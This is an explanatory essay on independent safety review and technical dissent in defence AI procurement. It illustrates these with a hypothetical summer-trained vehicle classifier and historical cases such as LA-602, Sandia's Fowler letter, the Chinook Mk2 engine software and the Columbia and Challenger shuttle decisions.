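# Independent safety review and technical dissent in defence AI programmes

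## What is an independent safety review?

An independent safety review is an examination of whether a system could cause unintended harm, carried out by people whose pay, promotion and orders do not come from the programme building it. In a defence AI programme, the system might be software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, steers an aircraft or suggests courses of action to a commander.

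An evaluator is a scientist, engineer or tester whose job is to judge whether a system works and is safe. A review often starts when one evaluator finds a reason to think that the system may not be safe. That reason and the evidence for it make up a safety concern. If officials go ahead anyway and the evaluator records a disagreement on technical grounds, that is technical dissent. What happens next depends on who else is involved in the programme and what the rules require them to do.

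### From research to the field

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), divides the typical military procurement cycle into six phases. The military works out what it needs, turns the need into technical requirements, looks for suppliers and invites bids, chooses a supplier, manages the contract and delivery, and reviews the result. With AI, these phases tend to overlap and repeat because developers keep retraining a model after the first version works.

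A company usually builds the system, though sometimes a government laboratory does. A programme manager spends defence budget money on it and is responsible for delivering it on time, within budget and to specification. Some of the evaluators who test the system work for the company, some for the programme manager and some for a test body elsewhere in the ministry. A more senior official or board approves the system for use in the field, and a military unit then uses it.

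*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing and evaluation from approval. Testing produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. That authority may fully accept an evaluator's report that a system is unsafe and still field it because going without it looks worse.

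A risk acceptance is a signed decision by a named approving official to go ahead with a known remaining risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains if the planned safeguards work as intended, so an estimate of it will be too low if they work less well than planned.

Users do some checking themselves. According to AFCEA, a US association for military communications, members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps test their algorithms every 90 days, and people stand over the analysts while the software labels an object as a tank. These checks are useful, but they happen after approval, and the unit doing them already depends on the tool.

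Suppose a company builds an image classifier (software that assigns labels to pictures) to find military vehicles in drone photographs. The company and the programme's own testers try it out between June and August, and it does well. The approver clears it in the autumn, and the first unit receives it in January, when there is snow on the ground. One evaluator had written to the programme manager that the test set contained no winter pictures.

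### Speaking, answering and stopping

The evaluator clearly had a right to speak, which means being able to raise a concern with someone in authority without asking permission or fearing punishment. The letter contains no information about two other things an evaluator might want, a duty to answer and a power to stop. A duty to answer requires a named official to respond to a concern, with reasons, within a set time. A power to stop is the authority to prevent testing, fielding or use until someone resolves the concern.

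The right to raise a concern, the duty to answer it and the power to halt work are distinct but easily confused. A confidential hotline gives people a right to speak, and perhaps nothing else. An advisory board may owe every complainant a reasoned reply but be unable to delay a delivery. A programme manager may be able to halt the work immediately, but can also ignore a written complaint if no rule requires a reply.

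A duty to answer a concern is weaker than it sounds, since "we considered this and disagree" is an answer. But it creates a record of who refused and why, so somebody else can check the reasons. A power to stop the system is stronger but has greater drawbacks. While the classifier is on hold, soldiers keep searching for vehicles by eye and make mistakes of their own, and an evaluator with a personal veto could delay a useful system over a concern that turns out to be wrong. That is an argument for giving the power to someone other than the person who raises the concern, in which case it matters a good deal how concerns reach whoever holds the power.

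Four questions bring out what a given route offers:

1. Who must receive the concern?
2. Must they answer it?
3. Who can halt the work?
4. Where does a refused concern go next?

In the classifier example, the programme manager might receive the letter but have no obligation to reply. The manager can halt the work but is also responsible for meeting the delivery date. If the manager rejects the concern, the evaluator can try escalation, which means taking an unresolved concern to a higher or separate authority. But if the only such authority is the manager's own superior, who has to meet the same schedule, the superior has the same reason to reject it.

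### Independence of money, command and evidence

An outside reviewer would help, provided that the reviewer is actually independent of the programme. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of such reviews and divided it into financial, managerial and technical independence.

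Financial independence means that somebody outside the programme controls the review's budget, so a manager who dislikes the findings cannot divert the funds. Managerial independence means that the reviewers report to somebody outside the programme and decide for themselves what to test, how to test it and which problems to pursue. Technical independence, as the committee defines it, requires reviewers who had no part in building the system and who bring their own test tools. With machine learning, independence depends largely on whether reviewers can get access to the model, its training data and its test records, and can gather fresh data, without relying on the goodwill of the people under review.

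A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was independent in command, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme office paid for part of its review work, so it was not financially independent.

A test office could have its own budget and chain of command and still depend on the supplier for every picture, label and score. In the classifier's case, it would rerun the company's summer test and report that it got the same result. Many military AI systems are proprietary, and in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon itself has access to the data it needs to check them and monitor their performance. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states' legal and policy commitments require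 buyers to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims.

Embedded reviewers, by contrast, work alongside the developers, attend the same inspections and report to the same level of management, so they see much of the work but have little control over it. The National Academies committee thought this arrangement could "only barely" count as independent, and warned that such reviewers may unconsciously approve a group's faulty decisions.

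However, US Air Force representatives told the committee that, in their experience, the further a review team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. Warnings are of little use if they arrive after the software has been delivered. For highly critical software, the committee therefore prefers to combine full independence with a close working relationship. Its example was the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory developed the software and a separate one checked it.

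### Why concerns about learned systems are hard to check

A reviewer with all three kinds of independence still has to find out whether the concern is correct. With conventional hardware, the reviewer can often do this by measurement, because an aircraft or a missile behaves the same way under the same conditions and testers can repeat the result. An image classifier, however, has no written rules for recognising a truck that a reviewer could inspect. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it labels the training pictures correctly, and often nobody can explain how a given picture led to a given label. Goussac and Boulanin note that formal proof methods are difficult to apply to such systems, so engineers rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture of how a system might fail. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025)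 similarly contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable ways, with AI systems, whose failures can depend on context.

Developers can set out what their tests show in a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Richard and colleagues, who call it an assurance case, break it into claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two. The invented classifier has a claim (it finds vehicles in drone photographs) and evidence (a good score on summer photographs). To connect them, someone would have to argue that summer photographs can stand in for winter ones, and nobody has done so.

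Published experiments, most of them on civilian tasks, suggest that nobody should assume a model will work as well in new conditions as it did in testing. Developers commonly hold back some pictures from training and test the model on those. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), aerial-image classifiers scored well on held-back pictures from their own dataset but worse on pictures from other datasets. Fang, Jeon and colleagues, a team that includes US Army researchers, list in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) some of the changes that degrade vehicle detectors, including environment, lighting, camera angle and vehicle type.

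Snow can severely degrade computer vision. *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) tested drone detectors on computer-generated city scenes, rendered in clear and bad weather with the camera and drone in identical positions. Snow raised the share of drones that the detectors missed by 15.8 percentage points on average, while false alarms hardly changed. Missed objects are hard for anyone monitoring a system in use to notice, because nothing appears on the screen to query. Other tasks show larger losses. In *SnowyLane* (2025), the accuracy of two road-lane detectors trained only on summer data fell to about 0.05 (1 is perfect) in heavy snow. In *One year in a forest* (2026), a vision network for robot navigation extracted 25 key frames (the reference images it uses to track position) from ten seconds of summer footage, but only one from ten seconds of winter footage.

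The evaluator's hunch could be wrong, though. Lenhard and colleagues also used real recordings from fixed cameras at two sites in summer and winter. Before any extra weather training, their specialised detector missed about 21% of drones in winter against 31% in summer at one site, and 2.5% against 7.6% at the other. Bare trees may hide drones less well than leafy ones. At the second site, however, a standard score that also reflects how accurately the detector locates each drone fell from 0.91 in summer to 0.75 in winter. Whether winter made the system worse therefore depends on whether missed drones or inaccurate locations matter more to the user.

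Winter conditions also vary. Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, trained building detectors on satellite images of the Warsaw region and picked the best one for each month. Detectors trained on summer images did distinctly worse on scenes from after September. The December detector did badly even on December scenes. On a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.422 at selection but a median of only 0.174 across December scenes from several years. Those scenes covered different test areas, but the July and August detectors' scores did not fall when their test areas changed in the same way, so location alone cannot explain the drop. The December detector had learned from one snow-covered scene, and it did poorly where the snow was different or absent. If the programme manager answered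 the evaluator's letter by adding one snowy day to the classifier's test set, the concern might well remain.

Updates cause a separate difficulty, because the system in use may no longer be the one that passed the test. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the think tank CSIS, reports that target-recognition models on drones need continuous real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy changes its methods. Russian forces have since painted vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse such models. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the painted vehicles no longer look like the pictures in the training set, and that the models must be retrained on thousands of new pictures. Retraining may help a model recognise striped vehicles but make it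 worse at something it used to do well, so the earlier tests need to be repeated.

AI agents can change without an update. They choose their own tools and sources, can keep a memory from one task to the next, and accumulate information as they work. Richard and colleagues point out that such an agent is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. They propose assigning a named owner to the uncertainty that tests cannot remove and defining the conditions under which the evidence expires.

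Rare failures are even harder to confirm or rule out by trial. If the classifier mistakes a school bus for a military truck once in ten thousand pictures, the error will very probably not appear in a few hundred trials. To draw firm conclusions about such a rare error, testers need very many trials in conditions that match real use, and even those provide weaker evidence if the model behaves differently under test. Until someone runs them, the evaluator cannot show that the fault exists and the programme manager cannot show that it doesn't, so whichever of them has the burden of proof will usually lose the dispute.

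## What happened when scientists took safety objections to senior officers?

When neither side in a safety dispute can prove its case, someone more senior has to decide how to proceed. Defence AI programmes have published little about how such disputes end, but some older weapons programmes left memos, letters and inquiry reports. In the earliest of these programmes, the American atomic bomb project, the burden of proof fell, unusually, on the people who wanted to go ahead.

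### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with each other. If the reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it, they would spread and burn off the atmosphere.

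Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the bomb research. Neither man was a soldier, and the Army was only beginning to take over the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later account of his reaction, that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He told Oppenheimer that if there was even a slight chance of this happening, the work had to stop.

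No regulation required anyone to check Teller's sums, but Hans Bethe, another member of the Berkeley group, did. He doubted the idea from the start and soon found assumptions in the sums that he thought unjustified, and the group went back to designing a bomb. The fuller calculation came later, at the Los Alamos laboratory. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whom Bethe called "a very good calculator". Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reported the result in LA-602.

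The report compares how fast reactions between nitrogen nuclei would heat a patch of air with how fast the electrons in that air would radiate energy away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of the energy would escape. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The report's safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, so the reaction dies out if the factor is above one.

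Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They treated each nucleus as a target of two barns (a barn is a unit of area for nuclear collisions), although measurements with other particles striking nitrogen had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction released the most energy they thought possible, and that all this energy stayed where it appeared. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and the safety factor fell below three at around 10 million electronvolts, or more than a hundred billion degrees.

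No bomb expected at the time could heat enough air to that temperature. According to the paper, a self-sustaining reaction would need a hot sphere about 57 metres in radius. A fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to produce one, whereas the bomb the project tested in July 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and take still more energy from them.

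The authors thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and that further work was highly desirable. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide.

LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb test, codenamed Trinity. It therefore could not have cleared the explosion, though some popular accounts place it six months before the test and say that it did. The physicists had satisfied themselves before the test, through calculations and arguments among colleagues, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but not everyone was completely reassured. When the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the officials who ran America's wartime science, briefly thought the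 atmosphere had caught fire.

Many retellings add that Compton would have abandoned the bomb if the odds of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, a figure from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with him. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability, and LA-602 gives no odds. It would be a mistake to cite this disputed anecdote as a risk limit the project applied.

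The check was poor as an independent review. Bethe belonged to the group whose work he was checking, Konopinski was working on a problem Teller had given him, and Teller co-wrote the final report. Teller was also the keenest advocate of a hydrogen bomb, whose safety the same calculation had to establish. However, any competent physicist could repeat the method, and its assumptions were biased against the answer everyone hoped for.

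### The Fowler letter and sixteen years of delay

Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the switches and wiring that should prevent an accidental explosion. In the late 1960s its engineers began studying what a burning aircraft would do to the bombs on board. Fire can char a circuit board until the insulation conducts electricity, and current may then reach the detonators by an unintended route.

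In 1968 the Pentagon required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a crash or fire be below one in a million. By 1972 Sandia had a design to meet that limit. Switches isolated the firing circuit and closed only when they received a unique electrical signal, while other parts failed early in a fire and disabled the weapon. Older weapons had no such system, and some were aboard bombers kept on alert, fuelled and ready to take off.

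Bob Peurifoy, a senior Sandia engineer, wanted the older weapons modified or withdrawn. Sandia's upper management told him, in effect, that this was not the laboratory's problem to solve. Its research money was for new designs, it could not make the armed services alter existing weapons, and the Defense Department had final responsibility for safety. In April 1974 Peurifoy and Glenn Fowler, Sandia's vice president for systems, briefed Major General Ernest Graves in Washington. Graves's duties at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency to which Sandia reported, included weapon safety. He listened to their briefing, but no action followed.

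Fowler then put the concern in writing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes his letter to Graves among its programme documents, with the subject "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". The letter cites one that Graves had sent him on 12 September 1974, so the two men were already corresponding. A vice president's signature made the warning harder to deny later, and Fowler was risking his career by signing. But Graves had no duty to answer, and he did not own the weapons. His agency closed in January 1975, after Congress divided its work between two new bodies.

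The new design went into new bombs, which began to enter the stockpile in 1976, but the older bombs stayed in service. Between 1975 and 1990, Sandia staff gave their presentation, known as the Burned Board briefing, to more than 5,000 people.

Some of the resistance came from pride. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an unclassified history of weapon safety, security and use control that focuses on the cultures of the time. In one story, which the National Security Archive retells, Sandia staff called certain switches "goofproofers" because they guarded against handling errors, and Air Force officers replied bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel. Safety changes also had military drawbacks, since a switch that stays open in a fire might also stay open in a war, and a bomb in the workshop for modification is not available for use.

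Some of the delay is harder to excuse. The National Security Archive, again drawing on Stevens, describes "evasive actions" by senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials to avoid questions about the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile carried by B-52 bombers. In September 1980 a B-52 carrying these missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. Gordon Moe led an Energy Department review of weapon safety in 1988. Peurifoy, by then a vice president, briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, who raised the matter with the Secretary of Energy. In 1990 the *Washington Post* published the story, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert.

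The House Armed Services Committee also appointed a panel of three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, who reported in December 1990. They found that many problems had been or were being fixed and that more remained, and they made seven main recommendations for a stronger safety process. Like the earlier reviewers, they were concerned that officials had known about serious issues for at least a decade without attending to them. The panel did not answer to the people who ran the weapons programme, though Foster had once directed a weapons laboratory. Cheney had already acted on the W69 by the time the panel's report confirmed and widened the concern.

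No American nuclear weapon exploded by accident in those sixteen years, but that is weak evidence that the officials were right not to hurry. If five aircraft had burned with weapons on board, and each fire had a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 95% chance of no explosion. A one-in-a-hundred risk is ten thousand times the Pentagon's limit.

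### The Chinook's engine software

In Britain in 1993, the objectors had an official role in the approval process. The RAF was sending its Chinook transport helicopters back to Boeing to be converted to the Mk2, or HC-2. The conversion replaced the hydro-mechanical engine controls with FADEC (full authority digital engine control), in which software regulates the flow of fuel to the engines. An engine can race out of control if it gets too much fuel, and it stops if it gets too little. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook crash* (2009), both the main channel and the backup relied on software.

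The test establishment at Boscombe Down judged whether new military aircraft were safe and effective, but it did not approve them. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) describes the approval process. Boscombe Down gave its data and advice to a project team in the part of the Ministry of Defence that bought equipment. That team built the safety case and made its own recommendation to a senior official, the Controller Aircraft, who issued a release. The Assistant Chief of the Air Staff then authorised the squadrons to fly.

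Boscombe Down was unhappy with how the engine manufacturer, Textron Lycoming, had qualified the software, so the ministry hired a contractor, EDS-Scicon, to examine it in July 1993. The contractor used static code analysis, which means studying a program's code without running it, and stopped after 17% of the code.

Boscombe Down's superintendent of engineering systems assessed the code in a memo of 30 September 1993, which Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) prints in full. The magazine campaigned for the pilots who died in a later crash, but the memo was written before it. The memo lists 21 category-one and 153 category-two anomalies. The superintendent would have considered one category-one and three to five category-two anomalies more reasonable. He called one anomaly, a reliance on an undocumented feature of the processor, "positively dangerous".

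He also went through the test record. All versions of the system together had run for less than 100,000 hours, mostly with development software. Less than 100 hours were relevant to the version under review, which he considered too little by a factor of more than 100,000. He concluded that nobody could independently verify the software, that further flight trials would not help, and that Boscombe Down could not recommend release. He urged the ministry to consider rewriting the software.

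The defence minister John Spellar later gave Parliament a milder account of the contractor's work (Hansard, 1997). He said EDS-Scicon had stopped its analysis because the software's documentation did not suit the method. The contractor had made 485 observations, he said, but considered none of them safety critical, and most concerned errors in the documents. Both accounts agree that the analysis was incomplete, but the superintendent held that software which could not be checked by the normal method had failed the check.

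The other disagreement was about whether the software was critical to safety. The superintendent cited a hazard analysis in which Boeing classed it as safety critical and warned that malfunctions "could have catastrophic effects". According to Computer Weekly's *Defence minister misleads Commons over Chinook*, the ministry overruled Boscombe Down on the grounds that FADEC was not critical to safety and had never caused an accident. Campaigners dispute the second claim and cite an accident in 1989. Even if the claim is correct, the version in question had run for less than 100 hours.

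On 12 October 1993 Boscombe Down's chief superintendent forwarded the memo to the ministry's Director of Helicopter Projects and confirmed it as the establishment's formal position. He acknowledged that Boscombe Down's refusal to recommend release would cause the director a problem, since going back to the old controls looked impractical. He promised to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk. He also asked for the rewritten software to enter service quickly, assuming that the ministry would release the existing version "in some form".

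Four weeks later, on 9 November, the Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release, and the RAF's own release followed shortly afterwards. Spiers rejected Boscombe Down's main advice but imposed the precautions that its testers had proposed as a second best, although Computer Weekly describes the decision as ignoring Boscombe Down. Crews had to make extra checks before flight, limit the helicopter's weight to 18 tonnes, avoid icing conditions and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup channel. Spiers was a named official accepting a known risk, but Boscombe Down had said the size of that risk could not be quantified.

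### Test crews stop, squadrons fly on

Over the next few months the squadrons reported a series of engine faults. Twice an engine cut out when a crew selected the backup channel, and once an engine accelerated by itself. Investigators often recorded "no fault found". At first the incidents all occurred on the ground. Then an engine overheated at least three times during one ordinary flight, significantly damaging its turbine.

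Boscombe Down's helicopter test squadron responded in a memo of 2 June 1994, which Computer Weekly also prints. The squadron complained that its recommendations on the engine control had "to date, been ignored". It would authorise no more Mk2 flying until somebody explained and corrected the faults, and it would no longer accept "no fault found" as an explanation. It pointed out that its own crews could plan flights around the known risks, whereas RAF crews had "no such luxury". It wanted Boscombe Down to recommend, in the strongest possible terms, that the RAF stop flying the Mk2 as well.

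The squadron could ground its own test aircraft but could not stop operational flights. It sent its memo to the Chinook project manager at Boscombe Down and to three of the establishment's superintendents, so somebody else would have had to take the request to the RAF.

Philip and colleagues do not consider the halt in test flying remarkable in itself. Testers had suspended the Mk2 trials on other occasions while manufacturers resolved technical questions, and a suspension did not cancel the clearances squadrons already had. The reviewers also write that the Army moved its troops by air after attacks on soldiers travelling by road in Northern Ireland, and that the Chinook had become indispensable. Commanders had to weigh the danger of an unfamiliar aircraft with a history of malfunctions against the danger of the roads, and the reviewers said they were in no position to criticise the commanders'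 choice.

Some in the RAF resented the testers. In a signed draft memo from the days after the crash, quoted by the campaigning site Campaign4Change, a senior officer wrote that Boscombe Down's attitude did "nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft". The squadrons' own incident reports were already giving crews reasons to distrust their engines, though he had a point that such distrust may make crews fly less well.

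The crews had concerns too. Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper, who commanded the Chinook detachment in Northern Ireland, felt unprepared to fly the Mk2 because some time had passed since his conversion training. He asked for its delivery to be delayed, but his superiors refused. The helicopter, ZD576, arrived on 31 May 1994. On 2 June, the date on the test squadron's memo, it flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Tapper and his co-pilot, Richard Cook, were carrying 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community to a conference.

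### Did the software cause the crash?

Nobody has shown that an engine-control fault caused the crash. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire destroyed much of the wreckage. Tony Cable, the civilian engineer who examined what was left, concluded that both engines had been running normally. He found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. But he also said he could not positively verify that the aircraft had been serviceable before impact, and he later told the Philip review that he could not dismiss an undetected malfunction. Computer Weekly points out that one engine-control unit contained a fault code and the other was too badly damaged to read.

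The RAF's board of inquiry thought the pilots had most probably chosen too shallow a climb to clear the high ground, but did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed the board's report overruled it and found both pilots negligent "to a gross degree". The RAF's rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The ministry defended the verdict for sixteen years, arguing that the evidence pointed to a controlled flight into the ground and that nobody had brought it new evidence.

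Two parliamentary committees disagreed about the engine control software. The Commons Defence Committee concluded in 1998 that the Mk2 fleet appeared to be operating reasonably safely and reliably. It was concerned that the software still lacked final approval, but did not think this raised safety-critical questions. Two years later the Public Accounts Committee called the helicopter's acceptance process flawed. Computer Weekly's *Chinook* quotes the committee's view that there was not "sufficient independent assurance" about the software in 1994 or in 2000. The ministry rejected the criticism and replied that the upgrade had arrived on time and below budget.

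In 2011 Lord Philip and three other privy counsellors recommended setting the negligence finding aside. They reasoned that the RAF had not met its own standard of proof, because Cable's report left a doubt and the engine malfunctions of 1993 and 1994 reinforced it. They expressly declined to compare the technical theories. Their review cleared the pilots without deciding whether Boscombe Down was right about the software, although people sometimes cite it as proof that Boscombe Down was right.

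The Chinook's later service counts in the ministry's favour. The minister Doug Henderson told Parliament that FADEC malfunctions had caused no accidents since the helicopter entered service (Hansard, 1999). Test flying resumed in October 1994, after Boscombe Down accepted the manufacturers' explanations, and the Chinook received its full release in September 1998. Philip and colleagues describe the Mk2 as a "highly successful aircraft".

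The software in that record differed slightly from the June 1994 version, however. According to Hansard (2001), the manufacturer made nine changes later in 1994. One stored the position of a pilot's control lever, to prevent an engine from shutting down, and another filtered the engine-speed readings. It had made no others by March 2001. The long safe record therefore counts against the 1993 judgement that the software was practically impossible to maintain and needed a complete rewrite. It is weaker evidence about the version the RAF first released, which flew for only a few months and produced the faults that alarmed the test squadron.

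Morning Star's *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families* (2026) reports that the families have asked since 2024 for a judge-led public inquiry and the release of all the files. In July 2026 the High Court refused them permission to challenge the government's decision not to order a new independent review. According to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on after High Court rules challenge ‘too late’*, the judge found that they had applied too late and did not rule on the merits. Their solicitor said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights. Liam Fox, who commissioned the Philip review as defence secretary, now supports a new review and believes he may have been misled about the helicopter's airworthiness.

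### Why Teller's question got an answer

Safety concerns are much easier to take seriously before anyone depends on the system, so Oppenheimer and Compton had an easier decision than Graves or Spiers. In July 1942 there was no bomb to withdraw from service and no delivery date to meet, and checking took only some of a few physicists' time. Fowler's remedy would have taken nuclear weapons off alert, and Boscombe Down's would have left the RAF short of helicopters in Northern Ireland and put soldiers back on the roads.

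Compton would also have died in the fire that Teller described, but the officials who released the Mk2 did not have to fly in it every day. The testers, who flew in it, stopped doing so.

The concerns also differed in whether a calculation could settle them. The physicists could assume the worst about every unknown and still show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Boscombe Down had no comparable calculation for the Chinook's engine software, which was too tangled to verify by reading and had run for too few hours to verify by testing. Sandia's engineers were in between, because they could burn a circuit board and show the result but could not say how often a real fire would set off a bomb. A learned image classifier is much more like the Chinook's software than the atmosphere, so an evaluator who doubts one should not expect a calculation like the one in LA-602 to settle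 the argument.

Formal standing helped less than one might expect. Boscombe Down had an official role, refused in writing and made a clear recommendation, but it could not stop the release and had no right to take its refusal above the Controller Aircraft. Fowler had less standing, and he made progress with his concern about the W69 only after it reached a senator and a newspaper, both outside the chain of command.

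Bethe's answer allowed the work at Los Alamos to continue, as nearly everyone in the project wanted, so the case does not show what happens when a check confirms the fear. Compton said he would have stopped the bomb if the calculations had come out differently, but by the summer of 1945 that would have meant closing a project with more than a hundred thousand workers during a war.

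## How does a review chain weaken an objection?

Fowler's letter and Boscombe Down's memo both reached officials who could have acted on them. In a longer chain of reviewers, the person who decides may never hear of a warning, or may not learn how serious it is. The fullest records of this come from inquiries into two American space shuttles and a British reconnaissance aircraft. Each case involved a contractor, a programme office, safety reviewers and senior officials who relied on what the others told them, although NASA is a civilian agency and none of the disputes concerned machine learning.

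### The last line of the slide

During the launch of the shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, tried to work out how much damage it had done. They relied on Boeing staff who ran Crater, a model that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The team presented its findings as slides to the Mission Evaluation Room, a group of engineers supporting the flight.

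The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes an analysis by Edward Tufte of Yale University, an expert on presenting information, of a slide titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A hurried reader could take the title to mean that the damage would be milder than predicted, but it referred to the choice of test models. The slide had 11 short sentences below the title, in a hierarchy of bullets and dashes. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test. The engineers were using a model calibrated on debris 640 times smaller than their estimate of what had hit the wing. (Later analysis reduced the ratio to about 400.) Tufte suggested that a better title would have said the models were irrelevant.

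The crucial fact stayed on the slide, but its writers had put it at the bottom as a pair of numbers without comment, which weakened the warning before any manager shortened it. The briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, and the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, spent three minutes on the subject. Engineers at two NASA centres had expressed much more alarm in e-mails, but these never reached the management team. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

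A clearer slide might not have saved the crew. The board listened to tapes of the management team's meetings and heard the team's leader hurrying towards a conclusion she had already reached, that the foam was not a "safety-of-flight" issue. Tufte's analysis is good evidence of how a summary loses information, but much weaker evidence that this loss decided the outcome.

The evaluator in the classifier example wrote that the test set contained no winter pictures. Two summaries later, this could easily become "seasonal coverage could be extended". Both statements are true, but probably only the original would make an approver stop and think.

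### Normalisation of deviance

Foam had hit shuttles before Columbia's flight. In October 2002, a piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster on another flight. At the readiness review for the next launch, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and went ahead. That flight landed safely, and nobody mentioned the October strike at the review for Columbia. During Columbia's flight, the leader of the management team looked up the reasoning behind the earlier decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

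The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this pattern its usual name, the normalisation of deviance, in a book on the 1986 Challenger disaster that the consultancy Aerossurance discusses in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. A system departs from its specification, no disaster follows, and after enough repetitions people treat the departure as normal without anyone having to decide to lower the standard.

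Challenger's boosters had rubber seals called O-rings to stop hot gas escaping through the joints, and on several flights the gas had eroded them. After the disaster Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, searched the readiness reviews for what his office had been told. One review included measurements of the erosion, and another in early 1985 referred back to it for technical data. After that, the reports recorded only that erosion had happened again and was not of concern. The booster project also did not count erosion as an anomaly, so its staff never entered it in the log that Aldrich's office checked.

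The foam records had a similar gap. NASA's problem database included only the strikes that someone had declared in-flight anomalies, so anyone searching it for a trend would have found too few. Once reviewers classify a problem as harmless, later reviewers have less evidence to challenge that classification.

The shuttle's 24 safe launches before Challenger's last flight were weak evidence that the risk was small, like the sixteen years without an accidental nuclear explosion. Even if the seals had had a one-in-fifty chance of destroying the vehicle on each flight, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would have been about 62%.

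### Who had to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked NASA to postpone Challenger's launch. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and on that flight, a year earlier, hot gas had blown past a seal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the hardware afterwards, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that this memory drove his efforts to stop the launch.

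In a teleconference, the company recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, an engineering manager at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, also rejected the company's reasoning. They had some grounds for objecting, since gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, an O-ring in a test rig had worked at 30°F, and the company was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. Boisjoly replied that the damage from the cold launch had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

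Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went on objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and the company now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, and all seven people on board died.

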